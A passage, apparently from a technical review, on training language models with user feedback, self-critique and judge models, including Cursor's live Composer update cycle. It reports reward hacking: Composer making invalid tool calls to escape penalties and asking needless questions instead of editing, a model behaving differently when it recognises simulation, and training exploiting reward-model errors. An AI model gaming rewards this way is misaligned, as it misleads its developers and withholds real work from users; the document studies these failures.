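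A model that ranks only its own drafts can't favour one because of who wrote it, but it can still favour text that is more familiar to it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses research that connects self-preference with *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is to the model. A judge with this bias would favour the most typical draft, much as the log-probability reward does in the theory by Fu and colleagues. The judge might also rate the draft to Maya above the user's edited version, because the user's phrasing is less like its own.

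Using several judges helps less if they are alike. *Who Judges Matters* also cites evidence that judges favour models from their own family and models that behave similarly. RLER's two models must share an architecture for their weights to merge, so they may share many biases. A panel of models from different developers would be a stronger check.

### Length and confidence

Judges have long had a reputation for preferring longer answers. Recent results suggest that the effect of training depends on the criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that gains were concentrated in criteria that check whether something is present, such as completeness. A model can easily satisfy these by adding text, and an unnecessary sentence doesn't lower its score unless a criterion forbids it.

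*Autorubric* (2026) found the opposite. Training Qwen3-4B on expert-written criteria for following instructions reduced its average response length by 33%, from 1,097 tokens to 733. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* notes that reinforcement learning often makes responses substantially longer, so Moonshot set a token limit for each type of task and penalized K2 for exceeding it. K2's core criteria also include giving succinct answers.

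A rubric can also create new biases. K2's rules penalise disclaimers and hedging, such as "this may not be accurate", and its criteria favour a single clear recommendation. Moonshot acknowledges that the model may therefore overstate its certainty. A critic following these rules could mark down an admission like "I couldn't check whether Maya is free on Thursday". Users' thumbs-downs may also discourage such admissions.

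### A separate judge

A judge with fixed weights can't drift along with the model. *Autorubric* used Gemini 3 Flash as its judge, and grading 50 training steps cost about $12. The number of test responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. But the average training score rose only from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined, so a fixed judge didn't guarantee continued improvement.

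The model can also learn to exploit whatever the judge overlooks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that stronger judges did not prevent this when the rubric left out important kinds of failure. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. If no criterion mentions invented facts, even an excellent judge that follows the rubric may reward an email that makes up a room number. Periodically comparing judgments made with and without the rubric could reveal what it is missing.

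### Fresh labels from outside

Outside labels can correct the model's critic. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trains a model to criticise each step of its reasoning and rewards the critic when its verdict on the final answer matches the answer key. The critic loses reward for approving a wrong answer, which stops the model from reinforcing its own mistaken judgements on problems that have an answer key.

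*StraTA* (2026) adds a small self-judgment reward to the rewards for real outcomes. An agent sets a strategy and then judges whether its steps follow it. Over the first 50 training steps, the accuracy of these judgments rose from 72.6% to 90.1%, as measured by GPT-5.5. The researchers also had GPT-5.5 check 200 attempts from each of two test environments for reward hacking, in which agents only appeared to follow their strategy. They concluded that the self-judgments were reliable in practice. The low weight also stops a wrong judgment from outweighing the real result.

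Outside labels are especially useful when a model writes its own rubrics, as in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the model in training also researches and writes the criteria for each task. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns that such a model could score full marks by writing a few trivial criteria, so its method also grades each answer against a rubric from an outside dataset. Criteria that every response already meets can't distinguish good reasoning from bad, so *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) rewards the model for writing criteria linked to correct final answers.

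K2's critic combines several of these safeguards, but Moonshot also changed many other things, so the model's strong results don't show how much each safeguard contributed. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, where an answer key is available, whereas only Maya's colleague can say whether the pleasantry should stay in an email.

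## Comparing user feedback with the model's own judgment

User feedback is worth collecting only for what the model would have missed by itself. For example, a model reviewing its email to Maya could check the meeting time against the request, but it couldn't work out that Maya and the user are old friends who find greetings silly. To measure what feedback adds, researchers have a model revise the same response with and without the user's feedback, then compare the results. Two studies did this with real complaints and reached opposite conclusions.

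### Rewriting with and without the complaint

Liu and colleagues took 1,000 requests each from the LMSYS and WildChat collections, all of which had drawn user complaints. GPT-4o-mini wrote two new answers to each request. For the *feedback version*, the prompt contained the request, the original response and the user's complaint. For the *fresh version*, it contained only the request. A reward model then scored the answers, either with or without the complaint in its input. The table shows the percentage of times the first answer in each comparison won.

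| Comparison | LMSYS, scorer saw complaint | LMSYS, scorer didn't | WildChat, scorer saw complaint | WildChat, scorer didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh version against original | 81 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| Feedback version against original | 89 | 61 | 84 | 46 |
| Feedback version against fresh version | 48 | 19 | 44 | 9 |

A scorer that wasn't given the user's complaint strongly preferred the fresh version to the feedback version. On WildChat, more than half the time, it even ranked the feedback version below the response the user had complained about. When the scorer was given the complaint, it preferred the feedback version to that response 84% of the time, so the rewrites did address what users had said.

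The 48% is harder to explain. The scorer had information about what the user wanted, yet it did not favor the answer written with that information. The design of the comparison may be part of the reason. To write the feedback version, GPT-4o-mini had to read a weaker model's response, and it may have kept some of that response's structure and faults. The fresh version was written without the complaint or the weak draft, so the feedback version could lose because of the draft even if the complaint was useful.

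### Training on the rewrites

Liu and colleagues also used SFT to train two small models on each kind of answer, with 20,000 conversations per setting and five runs. GPT-4 scored the models on MT-Bench, which has short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder ones. Both columns for each benchmark use requests that had drawn complaints.

| Model and data | MT-Bench, fresh | MT-Bench, feedback | WildBench, fresh | WildBench, feedback |
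|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Feedback helped on MT-Bench in three of the four settings and made no difference in the fourth. On WildBench it lowered scores in all four, by 4 to 20 points, and Vicuna ended up slightly below its untrained score of 26.0. The drop also appeared when GPT-4 judged the WildChat-trained Vicuna using WildBench's own instructions, with the fresh version scoring 4.8 and the feedback version 0.1.

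The paper also reports that training on requests that drew complaints worked better on MT-Bench than training on random requests in three of four settings, using fresh answers for both. Its results show this in only two settings, both with Vicuna. On WildBench, random requests did better in every setting, sometimes only slightly. In these experiments, complaints weren't a reliable guide even to where the model needed more training.

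Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already detailed, and that training on feedback teaches a model to guess at what users haven't said they want when it should follow the instructions closely. Their suggestion is consistent with the problem of users who change their minds after reading a draft.

### The case against the judges

Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the feedback works and the evaluation is at fault. To test this on responses with known errors, they took 500 difficult prompts, mostly in programming and mathematics, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote four faulty versions of each answer, 2,000 in total, each with one type of error: swapping cause and effect, deleting a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a logical condition. In one example, a database command to delete inactive accounts loses its condition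 and deletes every account. Gemini also wrote a short, casual user comment on each error. People checked 64 of the altered answers and judged 92.2% to be clearly wrong.

Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised each faulty answer with and without the comment. Unlike in the earlier study, both revisions started from the same draft. The researchers repeated the procedure with 1,000 real complaints from public conversations. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the revisions in two ways. It read the feedback and decided whether a revision had resolved the issue, and it separately compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback.

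| Reviser and data | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback | Judge preferred the only version that resolved the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% of 205 |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% of 574 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% | 34% of 215 |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% | 54% of 274 |

(The paper's text gives 42.7% and 77.9% for Qwen on planted errors, but two of its tables agree on the figures here.)

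With feedback, Gemini fixed about two thirds of the planted errors that it had left in place without it. The last column covers only the cases where the version revised with feedback resolved the issue and the other version didn't, so a perfect judge would score 100%. On Gemini's revisions of planted errors, the judge did little better than chance. On real complaints, it chose the answer that still had the problem in 62.8% of cases when Gemini had written the revisions and in 40.5% when Qwen had.

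When a model struggles to fix an error alone, a judge model also has more trouble telling whether a revision is right. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of Qwen's revisions in which only one was right. Gemini chose correctly 87.7% of the time for errors that Qwen could fix without help, but 72.2% of the time for errors that Qwen had fixed only with feedback. When Qwen judged its own revisions, it was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 80.8% for Gemini. This is a problem for self-critique, because a model judges its own responses least accurately where a user's comment would help most.

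### Why the judge picks the wrong version

One of the paper's own checks shows that its title is too strong in referring to a signal that language models "can not detect". Given an original answer and the same answer with a planted error, the judge preferred the original in 96.6% to 99.4% of cases, depending on the type of error. Even if all its misses had fallen among the 205 difficult cases, it would have been right on more than three quarters of them. The judge can spot most of these errors when nothing else differs, but it has trouble when a whole answer has changed and the faulty version reads better.

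With feedback, the models made more changes to content, such as correcting facts or logic. Without it, a larger share of their changes concerned tone, brevity and formatting. In a further test, Gemini started from the answers it had revised without feedback and revised them again, with or without the feedback. The judge preferred the second revision without feedback by 57.3% to 28.9%. In the 123 cases where only the feedback had led to a fix, the judge picked the fixed answer 34.2% of the time, favoring general polishing over the correction.

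How often judges miss a fix seems to depend heavily on which model wrote the answers. In a smaller test where the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B did the revising, feedback raised the share of resolved errors from 48.5% to 54.7%, and the judge chose the right version in 95.2% of the decisive cases. The paper presents this as the same trend, but the judge's result is nearly the opposite.

### How far the reply holds

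The resolution measure is also a judge's opinion, and both the judge and the model that wrote the feedback version had read the feedback. The measure therefore partly reflects whether the answer did what the user said, even if the user was wrong. This hardly matters with planted errors, because following the comment repairs a real mistake, and human labels agreed well with the judge's verdicts (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81). With real complaints, kappa was only 0.24 on 63 examples, closer to chance than to full agreement. This weakens both halves of the argument on real data. If some of the 215 supposed fixes weren't fixes, the judge may have had good reason to prefer the other answer.

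The experiment also used a favourable selection of feedback, since it included only the 47.9% of complaints that passed the relevance filter described earlier. Liu and colleagues had no such filter, so about half of their training feedback may have reflected personal taste or circumstance. The two results are compatible if complaints that would pass the filter improve the model and the rest harm it.

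The scorer in the earlier study had seen the complaint, so hiding the complaint can't explain that study's 48%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues never showed the complaint to the judge that compared their two revisions, so they don't know whether doing so would have removed its bias. Showing it to the judge would be an easy experiment and the most direct test of their explanation.

They also did not train a model, but they expect the benefit to carry over to training, and Jin and colleagues' work on user-guided rewrites gives this some support. In that work, the wording of the complaints helped when the evaluator knew the user's history but hardly mattered on standard benchmarks. An evaluator needs to know something about the user to recognize what the model learned from that user. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* shows that training on users' follow-up messages can improve a model's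 general scores, but it has no control in which the model learned from its own critiques, so it does not show that user feedback works better than self-critique.

### What a judge has to see

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, reach a similar conclusion without any user feedback. They found that what judges could see mattered more than which judge they used. In one of their examples, an assistant retrieves three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then replies that the passages don't give the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it could also see the passages, it pointed to the price range in the first one.

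On a benchmark of claims and their sources, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, where 0.5 is chance. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but paying more didn't make up for the missing source.

A blind judge can do harm when a model acts on its reports. In a test of instruction following, a program checked whether answers met a list of constraints. The model's first answers met 84% of them. After it revised them on the advice of a judge that couldn't see the task, they met 70%. Telling the model simply to revise raised the figure to 87%, and giving it an accurate list of what it had missed raised it to 90%. A judge that saw the user's request but not the constraints did almost as much damage as the blind one. (Most of the numerical predictions that Kumar and colleagues derived from their theory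 failed, so these measurements deserve more trust than the theory does.)

For an email assistant, the calendar, the earlier messages and the user's complaint are the equivalent of the missing source. Missing context affects training as well as evaluation, because developers often use a reward model to discard rewrites that score below the original response. Without that context, the filter discards many of the examples that contain something new. In the WildChat comparison above, a filter that hadn't seen the complaint would have discarded 54% of the feedback versions, compared with 16% for one that had.

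Showing the judge a reference answer can make it less precise. Kumar and colleagues found that, for news summaries, giving the judge a correct reference summary along with the article erased 82% of the precision gained from giving it the article alone. Many different summaries can be good, and the judge apparently treated departures from the reference as errors. Likewise, a user's edited email to Maya is only one of many good versions, so a judge given it as a reference might penalise the others.

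### Something is wrong, what is wrong, how to fix it

Users' comments vary in how much they reveal about an error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested three levels of detail on a sample of their planted errors. For a wrong meeting time, the comments would be "nope", "check the time" and "it's at 3, not 2". The table shows the increase in the share of errors each model resolved, in percentage points, compared with receiving no comment.

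| What the comment says | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Something is wrong | +3.4 | +10.3 |
| What is wrong | +6.3 | +16.7 |
| How to fix it | +9.3 | +31.6 |

A bare "nope" had about a third of the effect of a full correction for both models. That is surprisingly large for a signal as uninformative as a thumbs-down, but the conditions were ideal because each answer contained exactly one error and the comment was always justified. A real thumbs-down may refer to any of several faults, or to none. Even under these conditions, a vague comment could make results worse. Gemini restored swapped causes and effects, one of the error types, in 84.8% of cases without any comment but in 79.6% when told only that something was wrong, perhaps because it changed parts that were right.

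Qwen gained more from every level of feedback, and far more from being told the fix. Weak models apparently need to be given the answer, whereas strong ones can often find it once they know there is a problem. As models improve, the advantage of full corrections over polarity may therefore shrink, and both may add less to what the model can do on its own.

### Trying again

Some of the benefit of feedback comes from having another attempt. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki et al., 2026) separated this effect from that of the feedback itself on tasks with checkable answers. Open-weight models had up to ten attempts at each problem. Between attempts, they received no comment, their own comment or a comment from another model. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over models.

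| Task | Retry only | Own feedback | Best outside feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 43.9 | 48.6 | 60.5 |
| Codeforces (programming) | 52.8 | 57.0 | 68.7 |
| BBEH Linguini (language puzzles) | 12.0 | 12.6 | 21.6 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 18.2 | 26.9 | 33.2 |

A model's own comments added 0.6 to 8.7 points over plain retrying, and the best outside comments added 9.6 to 16.6. The outside figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the most helpful teacher for each model after seeing the results. Even plain retrying used outside information. A model got another attempt only if a checker had found its answer wrong, so each retry gave it the same information as a thumbs-down.

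In *FinLFQA* (2025), a benchmark of long answers to financial questions, which model received the feedback mattered more than which model gave it. A 3-billion-parameter model improved with comments from a 70-billion-parameter one, but a 1-billion-parameter model didn't, so very small models may not benefit from outside feedback at all. Every tested model got worse when it revised its answers using its own feedback.

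In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found an even wider gap on 1,000 problems, including law and humanities essays, which they graded with checklists. Gemini 2.5 Pro started with a low score and improved by 1.8 points over five rounds of revising without feedback. When told which checklist items it had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 improved by 79.7 points to 98.4%, and most other large models passed 90%. The models could make nearly any correction but couldn't tell on their own which ones were needed. These were 2025 models, and the feedback came directly from the grading checklists, so it was more complete than any user would provide.

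This differs from the result on planted errors, 86.3% of which Gemini 3 Flash fixed without help. Those were single mistakes that another model had deliberately added to otherwise correct answers. A model's natural mistakes come from gaps in its own knowledge or judgment, which also limit its review. Tests on natural mistakes are more realistic for measuring what users add.

The meaning of "self-feedback" varies between studies, so results need careful reading. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), the model comments on its own answer while it can see the correct answer and often the full solution. This tests how well the model can explain a known mistake, which is much easier than finding one.

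### Comparisons that include training

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained the same small model on mathematics with three kinds of feedback. One was a reward for correct final answers. The other two used hindsight distillation, but in place of a user's message the model saw either a complete reference solution or a step-by-step critique of its own attempt. Average accuracy reached 19.7% with rewards, 30.6% with reference solutions and 35.8% with critiques.

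The reference solutions were correct, but they used different notation and methods from the model's attempts. When given a reference solution, the model lowered the probability of nearly every word in its attempt, including the correct steps. The critique mainly changed the probabilities of words around the error. This suggests that replacing a whole response is a poor way to teach a small correction.

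The critique that worked best was much like an edit, so the result doesn't clearly favour critiques over user edits. The critic was told to copy correct steps word for word and rewrite only the wrong ones. When it wrote that a step was correct instead of repeating it, the model again lowered the probability of good text. A user who deletes one sentence from the email to Maya and leaves the rest alone gives the same kind of feedback. Nobody seems to have compared real edits and real critiques in this way, so the parallel with user edits remains a conjecture. The evidence is also thin: there were only 30 test problems, the critic saw the reference solution, and the best checkpoint was chosen on the test problems themselves. Critiques beat reference solutions by fewer than two problems.

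Rough feedback can still be useful. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) compared training on precise comments in the style of a professional reviewer with training on casual, subjective comments in the style of a user. Training on the user-style comments led to 32.8% accuracy in mathematics, 2.5 points lower than with the reviewer-style comments and 5.8 points higher than the model before this training. GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds, so the casual comments probably contained fewer mistakes and changes of mind than real users' comments.

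### The four signals side by side

The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) orders training methods by how much they compress a critique, from keeping its full text to reducing it to a single number. More text carries more information, but the survey warns that a model trained on full critiques may also learn to follow wrong ones. Detailed feedback is also of little use if it is rare or hard to clean.

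| Signal | Information carried | Coverage | Cost | Main bias | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User edit | A complete text, including what to keep | Only where people finish the text themselves | Removing facts the model couldn't have known | Keeps the draft's wording and any faults the user missed | Content and style in writing and coding tools |
| User critique | A direction, sometimes with the correction | Common in long conversations, but only about half applies to other users | A model must find, filter and interpret each one | Misreadings, new wishes and personal taste | Faults that users can describe, and personalisation |
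| Negative feedback | One bit for the whole response | Button presses are rare, rejected suggestions plentiful | Very little per label | Blames good parts along with bad ones and encourages caution | Learning when to stay silent, and finding weak areas |
| Self-critique | Only what the model already knows or can look up | Every response | Computing time | Shares the model's blind spots and favours polish | Faults that the model can check, and responses without a reaction |

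Filtering conversations for quality sharply reduces coverage. The curated dataset used for most of the results in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* contains roughly 3% of WildChat's conversations. A large service can tolerate that loss, but a small one might have to rely on cruder signals.

### Combining them

Training signals can cover each other's gaps. Wang and colleagues note that every reply they score has a vote, but only some replies contain a usable hint. Their simulated users were satisfied soonest when training used both. Misra and colleagues likewise found that combining losses from the same edits generally led to better policies than using a single loss.

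When signals disagree, it makes sense to trust the source with the best access to the fact in question. That is the calendar for a meeting time and the user for whether an email is too stiff. A user's edit is better evidence of the email's tone problem than a model's guess about a thumbs-down. The model's own critique is most useful for things the model can check, such as whether the draft left out part of the request. It should count for little on matters of taste, where training on it would mostly reinforce the model's existing habits. A user's objection to a justified refusal shouldn't be used as a label at all.

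Self-critique can also make a vague reaction, such as a thumbs-down, more informative. The reaction indicates that something in the draft is probably wrong, and the experiment with planted errors suggests that this information helps the model review it. The resulting revision is still a guess, so developers could wait to train on it until the user accepts something similar or other users edit similar drafts in the same direction.

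The judge that chooses between the old response and the revision should see the user's reaction. But a judge that sees it may favor a revision just for doing what the user asked, so it should also be asked separately whether the revision broke anything else. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked their resolution judge this, but their human annotators said they couldn't rule out new errors in long, technical answers. Where a program can run the code or compare the times, that check is more useful than another opinion.

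To test whether user feedback is worth collecting, developers can train a second model on revisions of the same drafts, for the same requests, made without the users' comments. If real users then edit both models' responses equally heavily, the comments added nothing that the model couldn't have found by trying again.

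## Running repeated updates on live feedback

After choosing their labels, developers must decide how much feedback to collect before each update, how much each update may change the model, and which tests a new version must pass. Cursor makes these decisions several times a day for its coding agent, Composer. Jackson and colleagues described the process in March 2026.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

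Cursor updates its Composer model in a repeating cycle. Software in the editor records how programmers respond to Composer, and Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. A training step then adjusts all of the model's weights, and Cursor deploys the new version if tests show no significant regressions.

Composer trains on simulated coding sessions before it trains on live feedback. Jackson and colleagues explain that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the work, and live feedback comes from real people. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, adds in the Sequoia Capital interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model sometimes recognises a simulated environment and behaves differently. Live training still has to come last, because people won't use a bad model and so won't give it any feedback. Cursor keeps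 the details of its reward secret.

### Large batches for noisy rewards

A programmer may delete good code because the plan changed, or keep bad code without reading it. This noise makes small improvements hard to detect unless the batch is large. Suppose programmers keep half of Composer's edits, and a different style of editing would raise that to 51%. It would take about 20,000 edits in each style for the difference to be twice its standard error. A difference of ten percentage points would take only about 200 edits in each style.

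Live feedback is also noisier because each request gets a single attempt. In simulation, the model can try the same task 16 or 128 times, and training compares the attempts with one another. If 4 of 16 succeed, each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. With only one live attempt, developers must compare its result with those of other requests. If 60% of all requests succeed, a failure on a nearly impossible task gets −0.6, although almost any attempt would have failed. These errors average out only over many requests. Cassano says each live update therefore uses a very large number of requests, and that Cursor's processors sit idle for long periods while the data come in.

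### Why old data mislead

Jackson and colleagues recommend training only, or almost only, on reactions to the current version. One reason they give is that reusing old logs, though it fills a batch faster, can cause over-correction. Suppose 60% of version 12's emails open with a pleasantry that users dislike, and an update cuts this to 10% in version 13. Training version 13 on the old log would keep correcting for the pleasantry as if most drafts still had it, and might remove greetings that users want.

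Meta tested a milder form of staleness, in which only the prompts were old. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained the same model either on prompts from conversations with its latest version or on prompts from conversations with earlier ones, and the model wrote new responses in both cases. In a live comparison, training on the recent prompts led to 10.6% more engagement per active user.

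Reward models go out of date too. A Meta reward model trained on annotators' choices up to late September 2024 was right on 60.8% of comparisons from that month's interactive chats. On the next three batches, from October to December, it scored between 50.0% and 51.3%, about the 50% expected from guessing. Retraining on each new batch restored its accuracy with little loss on older batches. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a method that retrains the reward model regularly during a training run. Every few hundred steps, the latest version of the language model answers all the training prompts, a stronger model grades the answers, and the reward model trains on those grades before the run continues.

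### How often to update

Companies' update cycles range from hours to weeks. At Airbnb, customer support staff compare suggested replies and record why they did or didn't use them. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that collecting these labels during normal work cut the retraining cycle from months to weeks.

| System | Time between versions | Main feedback |
|---|---|---|
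| Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | Accepted and rejected suggestions |
| Composer | About 5 hours | Programmers' reactions to the agent |
| Airbnb support | Weeks | Staff preferences and reasons |
| Meta's characters | About a month | Annotators' preferences, with some user signals |

Cursor can run short cycles partly because it doesn't have to send the whole model to its servers each time. Composer 2's weights take up about a terabyte, but the changes from one training step can be about 20 times smaller, and transferring them usually takes less than a minute.

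The cycle can't usefully be shorter than the time feedback takes to arrive. Users currently react within about an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. If tasks took eight hours, a five-hour cycle would train the model mostly on tasks that were quick or abandoned. Cassano expects Cursor to shorten its cycle for now, then lengthen it again as Composer takes on longer tasks.

### How far the model may drift

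The KL penalty introduced earlier keeps a model close to a reference, but if that reference is always the previous version, small changes can accumulate over many rounds. Suppose each round raises the log-probability of opening an email with "Great news!" by 0.1. After 30 rounds, the phrase is e³, or about 20, times as probable as at the start. A penalty measured against the original model would reflect the full change, but it would also hold back improvements that users want. Nie and colleagues compromise by using a moving average of the initial model and later checkpoints as the reference.

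Estimates of drift can also be unreliable. Developers estimate the KL divergence from sampled texts, using the ratio r of each text's probability under the reference model to its probability under the current model. A common estimate averages (r − 1) − log r, which varies little while the two models are close, but a single text can dominate the average when the current model has moved far from the reference. The value is about 0.005 at r = 1.1 and 992 at r = 1,000. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor therefore uses −log r alone in its simulated training, which gives −6.9 at r = 1,000.

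Meta also limits how much a new version may appear to improve. It measures this by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a reward model scores the new version's response above the old one's. Version 12 had a win rate of 70.7% with a reward model trained on user conversations, but only 43.7% with one trained on internal conversations. When users received this version, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the first reward model. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. The exact limit is based largely on one failure, but a disagreement this large between two reward models is a useful warning sign in any system.

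### Shared weights or a small adapter

Composer's updates change one set of weights for everyone, so each programmer's feedback can help or harm all the others. The alternative is to freeze the shared model and train a small adapter for each person. A mistaken label then harms only one user, and deleting the adapter undoes the damage.

But one person provides little data, so each label affects the model more. Kongsilp followed 20 small shopping assistants that trained every night on the reactions of simulated users. Seven of them trained on a failed attempt on the first night, and two weeks later six of those seven scored 0 to 3 out of 100, down from about 13 at the start. Of the other thirteen, twelve ended at 28 or higher and one never learned anything. An assistant had at most six examples on the first night, so one mistake could make up most of its training data. In a batch of billions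 of tokens, the same mistake would hardly matter unless many users made it.

Cursor is exploring a middle course, in which it would tailor Composer to particular organisations or types of work.

### UNO: an adapter for each kind of request

*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) groups feedback by topic instead of by person. Its system, UNO, has the model turn each user's comments into rules. If someone complains that a news report about a scientific paper is too technical, the rules might be to use plain language and emphasise the practical impact. The model rewrites its response to follow the rules, and the original and revised responses form a preference pair. UNO then clusters the logs so that each group contains similar requests with similar rules.

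For each cluster, UNO determines how much to rely on the feedback. The model predicts which rules would apply from the requests alone, without the users' comments. The distance between these predictions and the real rules is the *cognitive gap*. If the gap is small, UNO trains an adapter to answer such requests directly, using DPO plus an SFT term. A judge given the users' rules compares the adapter's answers with the original model's, and UNO keeps the adapter only if it wins often enough. If the gap is large or the adapter fails this test, UNO trains a critic instead. The original model writes a draft, the critic predicts what users would object to, and the original model then revises the draft. The original model alone answers requests unlike any cluster.

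The argument for using the gap this way comes from Bayes' rule. Let α be the share of good feedback, and let H and N be the shares of good and noisy feedback that have a small gap. The probability that a small-gap comment is noise is then

$$P(\text{noise} \mid \text{small gap}) = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,N}{(1-\alpha)\,N + \alpha\,H} \le \frac{1}{1 + \alpha H/N}$$

If half the feedback is good, and good feedback is nine times as likely as noisy feedback to have a small gap, then 10% of the small-gap feedback is noise. Wang and colleagues assume that good and noisy feedback look alike when the gap is large, so half of the large-gap feedback would be noise.

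Training the answering model only on rules it could have predicted is cautious, but those rules are the least valuable feedback a user can supply. UNO uses the surprising rules through a critic instead of training the answering model on them.

The table gives scores for phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, on a benchmark with simulated users. The four columns are task types, named by input and output length.

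| Training | Short–long | Short–short | Long–long | Long–short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 72.2 | 57.1 | 46.5 |
| SFT on all pairs | 67.0 | 70.4 | 55.6 | 39.0 |
| DPO on all pairs | 67.2 | 71.9 | 52.5 | 32.6 |
| UNO | 70.7 | 73.2 | 57.8 | 52.6 |

Ordinary SFT and DPO on the same preference data made three of the four scores worse. With Qwen3-8B the differences were smaller, but UNO again came first on all four tasks. Its answers take 1.5 to 1.8 times as long on average, because some requests need a draft, a critique and a revision.

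### Testing and rolling back a release

Cursor's main test, CursorBench, uses tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. The median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks, and the requests are shorter and vaguer. *Composer 2 Technical Report* also lists tests of behaviour beyond code correctness, which check how the model handles ambiguous requests and interruptions, and whether it starts editing when someone has only asked a question. Cursor runs its tests on a fixed copy of the editor and servers so that score changes come from the model.

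Tests like these take place before users see the new version. In an A/B test, developers randomly assign users to the old or the new version and compare what happens. Jackson and colleagues report these results for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that persist in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

Cursor gives no sample sizes or error bars and doesn't say whether these changes are relative. If 10% of follow-ups originally expressed dissatisfaction and the fall is relative, the new rate would be 9.69%. For that difference to be twice its standard error, each group would need roughly 70,000 follow-ups, or more if a few people sent many of them. Cursor could easily collect that many, so the results may well be reliable, but readers can't check. The first measure would also rise if Composer attempted fewer risky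 edits.

Meta's tests are slower and better documented. Each arm usually gets 10% of traffic for seven days, and Nie and colleagues calculate confidence intervals for the changes. Seven of the eight versions after launch increased engagement. A seven-day test can't fit into a five-hour cycle, so a loop that fast has to rely on automatic tests for most releases.

Small losses can then slip through. If every release made the model 0.1% worse at something, no test would notice the difference between neighbouring versions. At one release every five hours, the loss would reach 3% in a week and 13% in a month. Comparing each candidate with a fixed older version as well would reveal it, and so would leaving a small group of users on that version. (Good test results aren't a guarantee either, since OpenAI's checks in 2025 let through an update it soon had to withdraw.)

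A reward model can serve as an extra check before an update is released. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained one to predict which of Meta AI's responses would get a heart emoji. Across ten versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score for responses to 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. None of these versions had been trained directly on hearts. The check would be less reliable for a version that had, as version 12 of Meta's characters suggests.

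If developers deploy a bad version, they need the old weights to restore and a log of which version wrote each response. After a rollback from version 13 to version 12, reactions to version 13's responses are off-policy, so they shouldn't go straight into the next batch. Developers also have to fix any faulty reward code before the next update, or that update will bring the problem back. Updates trained as adapters are easier to withdraw because they leave the original model's weights unchanged.

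### Two gaps in Composer's reward

Composer avoided penalties in two ways. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, presumably because it looked like a technical fault. Since discarded examples never earned a negative reward, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

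If broken calls are discarded, the model is never penalized for making them, but each penalty for a valid attempt that fails still shifts some probability toward them. Cursor fixed this problem by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't say how the company noticed it.

The second case was harder to recognise because asking clarifying questions is often desirable. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it learned to ask a question whenever an edit was risky. Suppose, for illustration, that a good edit earns 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being good earns −0.2 on average, so asking is better even when the request is clear. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the share of responses containing edits was falling steeply, and it changed the reward until the share stabilised. The post doesn't give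 the new formula. In this example, a penalty of 0.3 for each question would make editing the better choice, but it would also discourage some useful questions.

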